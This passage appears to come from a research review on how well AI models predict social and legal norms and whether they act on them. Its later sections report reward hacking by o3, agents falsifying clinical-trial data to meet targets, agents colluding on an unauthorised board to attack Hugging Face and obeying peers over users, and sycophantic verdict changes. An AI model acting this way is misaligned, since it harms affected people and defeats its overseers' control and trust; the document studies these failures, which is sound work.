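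A model can get a high correlation across scenarios with little information about a particular society, because laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral nearly everywhere. The correlation across societies is a harder test because it requires predicting where people object to a given act more than they do elsewhere. The best average correlation in the study was 0.33, which means the estimates account for only about 11% of the variation between societies. Correcting for sampling noise raises the correlation to 0.40, or 16% of the variation.

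The models also underestimated the differences between societies. Suppose that an act has an average rating of +0.3 worldwide but −0.2 in one strict society. A model that predicts a lower rating for that society, but halves the difference, will estimate +0.05. A system that avoids acts with negative predicted ratings would then go ahead with an act that people there, on average, disapprove of. Within each society, though, the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, spreading their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did.

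In the American survey, the models beat at least 98% of participants. In the cross-cultural survey, Claude did best, and the other three models beat only about half of the respondents in an average society. Those three were too strict by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.2 for Claude. GPT-5's average error was 0.81 points in the West (a group that includes all of Europe) and 0.99 in Africa. Even the Western figure is 16% of the width of the scale, compared with 9% for the same model in the American survey. Much of the drop in accuracy must therefore come from differences between the surveys rather than from unfamiliar cultures. The cross-cultural survey used a different scale, and about 70% of its respondents were students.

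The models distinguished between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which would fit the view that models learn norms from what people write down. They call this interpretation provisional because the survey covers only 15 behaviours.

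In a test on 16 societies, asking the models in the local language slightly raised the correlation across societies, by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a particularly clean comparison because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured differences between the two, whether asked in English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the United States was the second-closest match for the fourth. These ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers. A system that lacks information about where it is would therefore tend to rely on a rough estimate of American views.

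The survey used convenience samples, so its averages may not represent whole populations. But the large number of students in the sample is probably not the main reason for the poor results, because asking GPT-5 about university students barely improved its match with their answers (the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.30). An earlier test, NormAd (Rao and others, 2025), asked models to judge the social acceptability of etiquette situations from 75 countries. Eriksson and colleagues argue that yes-or-no judgments can't measure cultural variation properly, because societies also differ in how far they accept an act.

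### Communities that write their own rules

Norms also vary within a country, and some small communities publish theirs. The discussion website Reddit hosts many thousands of communities, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write rules and remove comments that break them. Each subreddit is a small normative institution, and researchers can study both its written rules and its record of decisions.

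*PluRule*, by Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, is a test built from 13,371 rule violations in 1,989 subreddits. Each test case pairs a comment that broke a rule with an acceptable one from the same discussion. The model reads each comment in context and chooses which of the community's rules the comment broke, if any. GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering "none". Larger models and more context helped only marginally.

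The 58% figure somewhat understates how well the model could help a system decide whether to post a comment. The test counts an error when the model correctly identifies that a comment breaks a rule but names the wrong one, even though the system would still have made the right choice. But the model was given the community's written rules, which most informal communities don't have.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes how subreddits that share a rule such as "Be civil" interpret it differently, depending on their topics, their users' expectations and their moderators' past decisions. It trains a separate classifier on each subreddit's past removals to uncover that community's unwritten criteria.

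Training a model on decisions may also help it with communities it has never seen. *Asking for It* (Samory and Pamfile, 2026) trained models on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of communities, to pick the rule that best applied to a comment. These models beat the best earlier systems and also worked well on new communities and new rules. GPT-5.2's poor score may therefore partly reflect a lack of training on moderators' decisions, rather than a limit on what anyone could predict from the text.

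### Divided opinion

An average can hide disagreement. If 100 neighbours rate an act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), the average is 4 when half answer 1 and half answer 7. It is also 4 when everyone answers 4, meaning that they have no strong view. A system that predicted averages perfectly would treat the two neighbourhoods alike. But if anyone who answers 1 will complain when they see the act, and five randomly chosen neighbours see it, the chance of at least one complaint is 97% in the divided neighbourhood and zero in the other.

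Models' answers vary less than people's. Rai and colleagues asked their American participants and six models how strongly a wrongdoer and various observers would feel emotions such as shame, anger and compassion. People's answers were spread fairly evenly over the levels of intensity, while every model's were more concentrated, mostly around the middle. The models also predicted less common reactions less often than people did, or not at all. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions people predicted for the wrongdoer's family and close friends, but 4% to 11% of those the models predicted. For strangers, the figures were about 9% and close to zero.

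The models might still be able to predict how people's answers vary. They filled in the questionnaire much as a participant would, without playing any particular person. A forecaster who knew that most relatives would be angry and a few ashamed might reasonably answer "angry" every time. To test this, researchers would have to ask the models what share of people would give each answer.

Until then, the variety in a model's repeated answers is no better a guide to divided opinion than it was to the spread of judges' sentences. When models explicitly predict a split, they can err in the other direction, as the general-purpose models did on the US Supreme Court.

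*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreement among Reddit moderators, using 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits over five years. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, defined as one where at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. Some of these disputes were disagreements between people, while others only corrected mistakes by an automatic filter, such as removing a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list for a banned topic.

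The researchers gave language models each comment with its subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The table gives macro-F1 scores for four of the six models.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputes involving a bot | Disputes between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
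| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Random guessing scores about 0.50 when approvals and removals are equally common, as they were in the sample as a whole. The models did only modestly better than chance when the moderators agreed, and about as well as chance when they disagreed.

Part of the second result is unavoidable. Alipour and colleagues counted the last action as the right answer, which in a disputed case depends partly on which moderator looked at it last. (When one human moderator reversed another, the one who prevailed had 51 more days of experience on average.) An ideal forecaster might put the chance of removal in a disputed case at 55%, but the test accepted only "approve" or "remove", so it can't show whether the models could identify close cases.

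The models also lacked information that the moderators had, because they didn't see the rest of the conversation. To measure how much the text of a comment reveals about its fate, the researchers trained a separate classifier and calculated

$$\log_2 p(y\mid x)-\log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome after reading the comment, and $p(y)$ is that outcome's base rate. A negative value means that the text pointed the wrong way. One comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" scored −2.4, because the moderators disagreed about it and eventually removed it. With a base rate of about one half, the classifier must have given removal a chance of about 9%. Nothing in such a cheerful comment explains why anyone would remove it.

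By this measure, disputes between humans were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions. But undisputed cases that involved a bot were also hard to predict, so a system can't assume that people disagree about a case just because it finds the case hard to predict.

The 24 subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so disputes may be less common elsewhere. The logs end in November 2022, and several of the language models are small. Communities differed widely even within this group. In a statistical model of the disputed cases, Llama 70B's chance of matching a human moderator's action ranged from about 46% in one typical subreddit to 60% in another.

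### Norms that have changed

A model has no information about a change that happened after its training ended unless someone supplies it. Its training data may cover older changes, which people have had years to write about. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models could track such changes, using a survey from 2000 to 2003 that shared 26 societies and 120 scenarios with the new one. They asked each model to estimate today's ratings and those of twenty years ago, then checked whether the estimates changed in the same direction as the survey results.

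| Forecaster | Direction right, all scenarios | Direction right, without the headphones scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Always "more permissive" | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 62% |

Three of the models did worse than the simple rule. Gemini did better, though the low end of its 95% range for all scenarios (56% to 74%) equals the rule's score. Gemini also greatly underestimated how much norms had changed. Its estimates changed by only 0.23 points for every extra point of measured change.

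Across all the scenarios, GPT-5's estimates of the changes between the surveys correlated weakly with the measured changes (0.24). Without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, the correlation was −0.08. Portable music players became ubiquitous between the surveys, and GPT-5 seems to have picked up this well-known change in public behavior and little else.

The test was somewhat too strict. It counted any measured change larger than 0.01 points, and changes that small could easily be noise, so even a perfect forecaster would have got some directions wrong. Some of the measured change may also come from the two surveys questioning different people. But the models had the advantage of training on text from both periods, which they would not have for a norm that changed last month.

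The obvious remedy is to give the model recent decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tried this with Jev and Laya, two models that read text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. In one comparison on the *PluRule* cases, a model first received only the subreddit's rules, then the rules plus the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit. The researchers kept the list of possible answers the same so that the past decisions couldn't help simply by narrowing the choice. In comparisons of this kind, Jev generally chose the right answer more often with the past decisions.

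Laya benefited less consistently. It often found violations more or less frequently than before without getting better at telling them from acceptable comments. A model that is shown five removals and then recommends removal more often may have learned only that this community removes many comments.

A system that looks up past decisions also handles settled norms more easily than recent changes. Suppose a subreddit has made 1,000 similar decisions and reversed its policy before the last 20. If a search picks five of the 1,000 ignoring date, there is about a 90% chance that all five follow the old policy. They would make the system more confident in a norm that no longer exists. To avoid this, the system would have to search by date as well as similarity. For courts, it would also have to account for the fact that one ruling from a higher court can outweigh hundreds of earlier ones.

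Even when a model is given the right ruling, it might not follow it. Mazzoni and Failla cite research in which examples still helped models when some of the examples' answers were wrong, because models also learn from examples what kind of answer to give. In other research they cite, larger models were better at setting aside what they had learned in training when the examples contradicted it, so the strongest models may be more likely to follow a new ruling. The moderation experiment did not test this directly. A direct test would involve giving a model a ruling that overturns a precedent from its training data, then asking it about new cases that would have different outcomes under the old and new law.

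### The same act by a machine

All of these tests concern acts by people. Eriksson and colleagues, for example, told the models to imagine "someone performing the behavior". Relying on such predictions to guide an AI system's own conduct assumes that people would judge an act the same way if a machine did it.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested that assumption with two games that economists use to study fairness. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. The researchers asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate it was to divide £10 in each possible way, using whole pounds. About half of the participants rated decisions made by a person, and the rest rated decisions that the person had delegated to a language model.

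Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating in their group, which encouraged them to report what they thought the shared norm was rather than their own opinion. They used a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

| Amount given to the other person | Change in average rating when a language model decided |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
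| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

The equal split had the highest rating in both groups, but every split that gave away £7 or less was rated lower when a language model chose it. A drop of 0.20 would result if about 30% of participants moved their answer down by one step. Some people seem to expect more generosity from a machine, since nearly twice as many participants gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when a language model was deciding.

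The second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. Their ratings did not differ significantly overall between rejections by a human and rejections by a language model on a person's behalf. But participants found it more appropriate to reject an offer when a language model had made it. This effect appeared for generous offers, although Niszczota and Antoniou had expected it to be strongest for low ones. Ratings for rejecting an offer of 6 or more out of 10 were 0.12 to 0.17 points higher if the offer came from a language model.

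A model that has learned norms from writing about people could therefore correctly predict how people would judge a human and still be wrong about how they would judge the model itself. The correction needed is about 0.2 for an equal split and zero for rejecting an offer, so subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction wouldn't work. Researchers have not measured the correction for most of what AI agents do. The experiments also date from September and October 2025, and these norms may change quickly as people gain experience with machines.

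The effect would matter more to some systems than to others. A system that ranks its options and picks the most appropriate one would still choose the equal split, but a system that avoids any option rated below a cutoff might do something that people would accept from a person but not from a machine.

It is also unclear whether participants disliked how the language model divided the money or the person's decision to let it choose. If they objected to the delegation, a better split would not fix the problem, and the system would have to predict whether people want it to make the decision at all. Niszczota and Antoniou collected judgments only from people, so their experiments don't show whether a language model would predict the lower ratings if it were told that a machine was making the choice.

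## Do models act on the norms they can predict?

Most tests of prediction evaluate only the model's answer. Deference also requires the model to act on that answer, and to give the same answer whether or not it or its user has something to gain. Several recent studies describe models that can correctly identify a limit and still cross it.

### Cheating and admitting it

METR, a research organisation, tests how well AI agents write software and carry out AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 sometimes got a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of solving the problem. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it submitted an answer that the scorer had already calculated. When METR asked 10 times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3's answer was no every time.

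Unlike the system that went in circles in the boat-racing game, o3 could evidently identify what its designers wanted, at least when asked. Telling it in advance what they wanted made little difference. METR tried adding various instructions to one task, such as not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists, although METR acknowledges that the story looked contrived and that o3 may have treated the tasks as a game.

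The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its conduct was what the user wanted. METR knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way, although people attempting the tasks could earn more by scoring higher.

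### The same dilemma from two positions

METR asked for o3's judgment after the event. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared judgment and action more systematically, using small open models and 248 invented dilemmas. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if it reports less than 30, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. She can report 38, alter some records and report 29, or ask for an extension.

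The model OLMo-3-7B consistently chose the honest report when asked what Dana should do, but when told "You are Dana", it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Reblitz-Richardson then selected 136 dilemmas in which OLMo's judgment was stable but its actions were either mixed or clearly at odds with that judgment. In 19% of them, OLMo usually took an option it had judged wrong. Because the dilemmas were selected this way, the 19% does not estimate how often the model would do so in general. The figure was 10% when the story contained no temptation, but the difference is uncertain, with a 95% range from 0 to 19 points.

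The probabilities that the model assigned to each option give a more precise measure. Let $a$ be the average probability of the wrongful option when the model acts and $j$ the probability when it judges, and let $a_0$ and $j_0$ be the same quantities without the temptation. The effect of the temptation on the gap is

$$(a-j)-(a_0-j_0).$$

The four averages were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16. The effect, calculated from the unrounded averages, was about 0.05, with a range from 0.02 to 0.09. The temptation therefore widens the gap, but two thirds of the gap remains without it. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the model reasoned before giving its judgment but had to act immediately by naming a letter.

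Reasoning about what was at stake before acting brought the model's choices closer to its judgment than an equally long exercise unrelated to morality did. But it mainly brought them closer to the written rule. In a separate set of dilemmas, where following an approval rule would have harmed someone absent, reasoning still moved OLMo towards the rule. This is a poor result for a proposal meant to handle cases where the written instructions are wrong.

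Only two of the five models tested, OLMo and Meta's Llama 3.1, had a detectable gap. Tulu 3, another of the five, had none, although it was built from the same base model as Llama and differs only in its later training. The gap therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, and they may be able to remove it. Larger models could still behave differently.

### Agents with a target to meet

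The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents in 40 simulated workplaces. Each agent had rules to follow and a performance target that it could meet only, or more easily, by breaking them. One version of the instructions demanded that the agent meet the target, and the other only mentioned that meeting it was desirable.

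| Model | Serious violations, result desirable | Serious violations, result demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56% | 69% |

The current version of the study tests 12 models, including these four, and most of the 12 committed serious violations in at least a quarter of their runs. Four AI judges scored the runs, and at least three of them agreed on 96.5% of the runs. Li and colleagues also report that models often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards.

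Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted how norms differ between societies better than the other three models Eriksson and colleagues tested, yet it broke the rules in more than 40% of these runs. A developer therefore can't infer how well a model follows norms from how well it predicts them, or vice versa. The two tests concern very different norms, so the results don't show that knowledge of norms makes a model less compliant. The scenarios were designed to tempt the agents, so the rates don't indicate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Even Claude's perfect record is compatible with failure in up to about 9% of such scenarios.

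Asking a model to commit to rules beforehand is not an adequate check on whether it will follow them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model strongly committed to following the rules in every run, but then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. The commitments therefore couldn't be used to predict when a model would break the rules.

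### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined whether the agents knew this was outside their task.

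The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found frequent statements that the conduct was unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They found no agent that had concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task.

This recognition rarely changed what the agents did. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another refrained from shutting down or deleting the company's machines, but kept using access it should not have had. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then gave its reasons for going ahead: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

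Some of the agents deferred to each other rather than to the people they worked for. They developed conventions for telling each other to wait or stop, and often obeyed them. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing a researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. The board worked as a rudimentary normative institution whose members treated some acts as wrongful but the attack itself as normal. An agent that is good at picking up the norms of any group it joins could therefore become less likely to follow the norms of the people it works for.

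METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts and warns that these systems were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. Similar incidents have occurred. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. A list of incidents can't show how common such conduct is, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

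### Can a good advocate change the verdict?

A model that follows its predictions faithfully is still unreliable if somebody can easily change them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

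Four models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 short arguments. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The instructions asked how a court in that country should decide, so the study tests how models apply the law more than how well they predict rulings. The 20 judges included some models more than once, with different amounts of reasoning allowed. The study randomly assigned the side each advocate argued, so if a judge had ignored the arguments, every advocate would have won about half the time.

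Instead, the more persuasive advocate won between 58% and 70% of trials on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90%. If an advocate wins a share $w$ of its trials, then the share of disputes it would have won from either side is at least

$$2w-1.$$

A win rate of 60% means that the choice of advocate decided at least a fifth of the disputes, and a rate of 90% means at least four fifths.

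| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Strongest beats weakest | Verdict changes when the order of the sides is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers swapped only the order of the two sides. This share ranged from 11% to 58% across all the judges. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time, so GPT-5 nano probably appeared to resist good advocates only because it couldn't tell which argument was better.

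It is therefore hard to say which features make a model easier to persuade. Larger models and those with more reasoning were often harder to sway, but there were many exceptions. The pattern was clearer when the judges heard only one side. Small models changed their verdicts much more often than the large commercial ones, while extra reasoning helped only slightly and inconsistently.

A judge should respond to better arguments, so being open to persuasion is not in itself a fault. Suttle and Lillis found some signs that legal substance mattered, such as advocates doing slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case. But the model judges may also have responded to features that lawyers would not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed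 with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their rankings are weak evidence of which arguments were better. Nobody has yet tested real judges on the same pairs of arguments, and they might be just as easy to sway in cases this close.

### When the user argues back

The one-sided trial also tested whether it matters who makes the argument. Each judge first decided the case without hearing from either side, then read an argument for the opposite result, either in a new conversation or as the user's reply to its verdict.

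| Judge | Changed its verdict in a new conversation | Changed its verdict after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |

GPT-5.1 became slightly more stubborn when it saw its own earlier answer, as one might expect, but the Claude models became much less stubborn. Since the facts and the pool of arguments were the same, the legal merits can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which they trace to training for helpfulness. The problem largely disappears when two advocates disagree, because there is no single user to agree with.

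People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a flatmate usually give only their own side, so their questions are closer to the one-sided trial. But a legal appeal is a poor substitute for a quarrel, and the trial had no community verdict to compare with the model's answer. The Reddit anecdotes that Lourie and colleagues collected would allow a more direct test, because the forum's members also judged each conflict from one person's account.

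If the forum usually sided with the narrator, a model that always agreed with the user would have high overall accuracy. A more informative measure is how often the model excuses narrators whom the forum blamed. Researchers could also retell each story from the other person's side and check whether the model tells both people they were right.

### Why does conduct depart from the prediction?

A model may break a norm because it didn't consider the norm when it acted, or because it gave something else more weight. The interests of the model or its user may also have distorted the prediction itself.

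Failure to consider the norm may explain much of OLMo's behaviour, because the gap was present without temptation and shrank when the model reasoned about the stakes. It doesn't explain o3's behaviour well, because if o3 had just failed to consider the norm, reminding it not to cheat should have helped. It also can't explain the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents that wrote down the objection and carried on. In those cases, the task or the example of other agents seems to have outweighed the norm.

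A model's text often doesn't show why it violated a norm. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive use of software tools. In 8.6% of them, the model refused or objected in words but still took the harmful action. In 86%, it complied without objecting. It may never have considered the norm, or it may have overridden the norm without saying so.

Even when a model states a reason for an action, that reason may not be the cause. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in simple navigation puzzles, giving a model the reasoning from a different decision changed its action to match that reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore influence what a model does, but the paper's measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

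Distortion is harder to distinguish from outweighing. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial and found only 30. Another 25 patients had test results just above the eligibility limit. The agent had no evidence that these results were wrong, but it wrote that they were probably data entry errors and replaced them with invented values that met the limit. The target may have distorted the agent's view of the facts, so that the change seemed permissible, or the agent may have recognised the falsification and produced an excuse.

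Reblitz-Richardson's experiment can't settle this either, because it recorded the model's judgment of Dana from the outside but did not collect a separate judgment while the model was playing her. A better test would interrupt an agent just before it acts, ask what the relevant community would think, and ask a copy of the model with no target the same question. If the answers differ, the target has distorted the prediction. If both answers are that the community would consider the act wrongful, and the agent does it anyway, the norm was outweighed.

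The evidence that a user can distort a verdict is stronger, at least for the Claude models in the legal trial. A designer could reduce that risk by getting the prediction from a separate model that isn't shown which answer the user wants. This would not help with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because many of them already had the right answer.

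## When would measured accuracy justify deferring to a predicted verdict?

A court's ruling settles a dispute even if the judge made a mistake, but a model's forecast of that ruling does not. The loser may appeal the ruling, but everyone else can plan around it until a higher court reverses it. If the forecast is wrong, the system that relied on it has broken the norm, and the person it harmed has little reason to accept the forecast as an excuse.

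Reasons to defer to an institution don't automatically justify deferring to a forecast of its decisions. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people benefit from following an institution they partly disagree with because everyone else follows the same verdicts. A private forecast provides that benefit only when it matches the verdict others will follow.

If a decision already exists, a system should look it up rather than predict it. Prediction is for the many acts that no institution has ruled on, and even then the system can usually ask before acting.

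### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how accurate a forecast must be before a system should act on it without asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the institution would approve of the act, $L$ the net loss if the system acts and the institution would have disapproved, and $c$ the cost of asking someone who knows the answer. Acting at once has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, while asking costs $c$ for certain. Acting without asking is better only if

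$$(1-p)L<c.$$

Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 82% of one term's Supreme Court cases. If $p$ is 0.82 and the burden of asking, $c$, is 2, the system should act on its own only when the loss, $L$, is below about 11. If $L$ is 100, $p$ must exceed 0.98 for the system to act without asking. The units don't matter, because for a given $p$ the answer depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $c$.

| Loss from a wrongful act, if asking costs 2 | Chance of approval needed to act without asking |
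|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 11 | 82% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

The system can also drop the idea, neither acting nor asking. If an approved act brings a benefit of $b$, asking is better than dropping the idea only when $pb > c$, which with these numbers means a benefit above about 2.4. The worker who sees a vase in her way walks around it rather than phoning the owner to ask whether she may break it, because the detour takes almost no effort.

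The rule also assumes that asking always gives the right answer. A lawyer's opinion is also a prediction, though usually a better informed one. If asking would prevent only a share $s$ of the wrongful acts, the condition for acting alone becomes $(1-p)sL<c$. When $s$ is one half, the system in the first example should act alone for losses up to 22 instead of 11.

Using 82% for $p$ is not quite right, because accuracy is an average over every case and the rule requires the chance of approval in the case at hand. At the very least, it requires the share of predicted approvals that turn out to be correct. Suppose a model judges 1,000 acts, of which 900 are acceptable, and is right about 82% of the acceptable acts and 82% of the wrongful ones. It will approve 738 acceptable acts and 18 wrongful ones, so almost 98% of its approvals are right. If only 500 of the acts are acceptable, 82% of its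 approvals are right. The same accuracy can therefore support very different decisions, depending on how many of the acts a system considers are wrongful.

### Overconfidence costs more than caution

A system applying the rule has only an estimate, $q$, of $p$, so it will act whenever the loss is below $c/(1-q)$. If it estimates a 98% chance of approval when the real chance is 90%, it will act alone on anything with a loss of up to 100, although it should start asking at 20. On an act with a loss just under 100, its estimate implies an average loss of about 2, but the actual average is about 10.

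Underestimating $p$ does much less harm than overestimating it. An underestimate will sometimes make the system ask when it didn't need to, which loses at most $c$ each time, while the loss from an overestimate has no such limit because it grows with $L$. A designer who doubts a model's calibration therefore has good reason to lower its estimates before applying the rule.

Small errors in a probability estimate matter most near certainty. Estimating 52% instead of 50% barely changes the expected loss, but a system that estimates 99% when the truth is 97% faces three times the risk of error it estimated. To be 95% confident that a class of forecasts is right at least 98% of the time, a researcher would need about 149 correct forecasts in a row. In Stiglitz's Supreme Court test, only about 14 cases in the term had a forecast with at least 75% confidence. At that rate, testing the 98% claim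 would take more than ten years.

Larger collections of cases help. In Lera and colleagues' study of civil lawsuits, the most confident forecasts were right 95% to 97% of the time, though such forecasts were rare. If forecasts of approval were as reliable, a system following the rule could act alone on losses of up to about 40 to 67.

### A thousand copies of one mistake

A company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 of them face the same doubtful question, each with a 98% chance of being right. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 would act wrongfully, and the number would nearly always fall between 11 and 29. But copies with the same training and facts will tend to give the same answer. If they all gave the same answer, there would be a 98% chance that none of them acted wrongfully and a 2% chance that all 1,000 did.

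The expected number of wrongful acts is 20 either way, but the risk of a disaster is very different. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two of $N$ copies, the standard deviation of the number of wrongful acts is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]}.$$

If the mistakes are independent, this is about 4. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 44. Using models from several developers would help less than one might hope, because different models tend to make the same mistakes about everyday norms.

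Shared mistakes also change when a system should ask. Suppose one wrongful act causes a loss of only 1, and asking causes a loss of 2. A copy deciding alone has an expected loss of 0.02 from acting, so it acts without asking. But if one answer could serve all 1,000 copies, the loss of 2 from asking once should be compared with their total expected loss of 20. They should therefore ask once and share the answer. This works only if the copies, or the company running them, can tell that they face the same question.

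*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. For example, many sophisticated agents could learn to get around safeguards against financial market manipulation. A correct prediction that a court would accept one trade is then a poor guide to whether it would accept a million similar ones.

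The institution can also be a source of shared error. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changed how every law-following agent interpreted a statute. Even an honest judge's unusual views would have enormous effects, and people would have a strong incentive to pressure her. They suggest sending such disputes to a randomly chosen panel of judges, much as three-judge panels hear certain American election cases. If each of three judges had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong about 10% of the time, and those mistakes would still reach every agent.

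### Is a predicted punishment a reason to obey?

An older dispute is about whether a forecast should be followed at all, however accurate it is. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a legal duty as "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make someone suffer for doing, or failing to do, certain things. He wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a bad man does, who cares about what will happen to him and not about his conscience. On this view, there is nothing more to the law than what a system that forecasts rulings perfectly can predict.

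The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered that this leaves out how people use rules. Someone who watches a traffic light for an hour can predict that cars will stop when it turns red, but to the drivers the red light is a reason to stop and a reason to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called this the internal point of view. Drivers can have it without thinking the rule is morally good, as long as they use the rule to guide their own conduct and judge other people's. A prediction of punishment is a much weaker reason to stop, because it disappears when a driver is unlikely to be caught, as on an empty road at night.

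O'Keefe and colleagues apply the contrast to AI agents. They call an agent a henchman if it obeys the law only when breaking it would probably do its principal more harm than good. They consider such agents especially dangerous in government, where human officials now have personal reasons to refuse illegal orders, such as fear of prosecution, that an AI agent would lack.

The decision rule can describe either kind of agent, depending on what harm $L$ includes. Suppose a wrongful act does 100 units of harm and victims discover one such act in ten. A henchman that expects its principal to pay for the harm only when a victim discovers it sets $L$ to 10. If the chance of approval is 82%, its expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the cost of asking, so it acts. An agent that counts all the harm sets $L$ to 100, so its expected loss is 18 and it asks. Both agents use the same forecast, so making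 it more accurate would not lead the henchman to count the harm that victims never discover.

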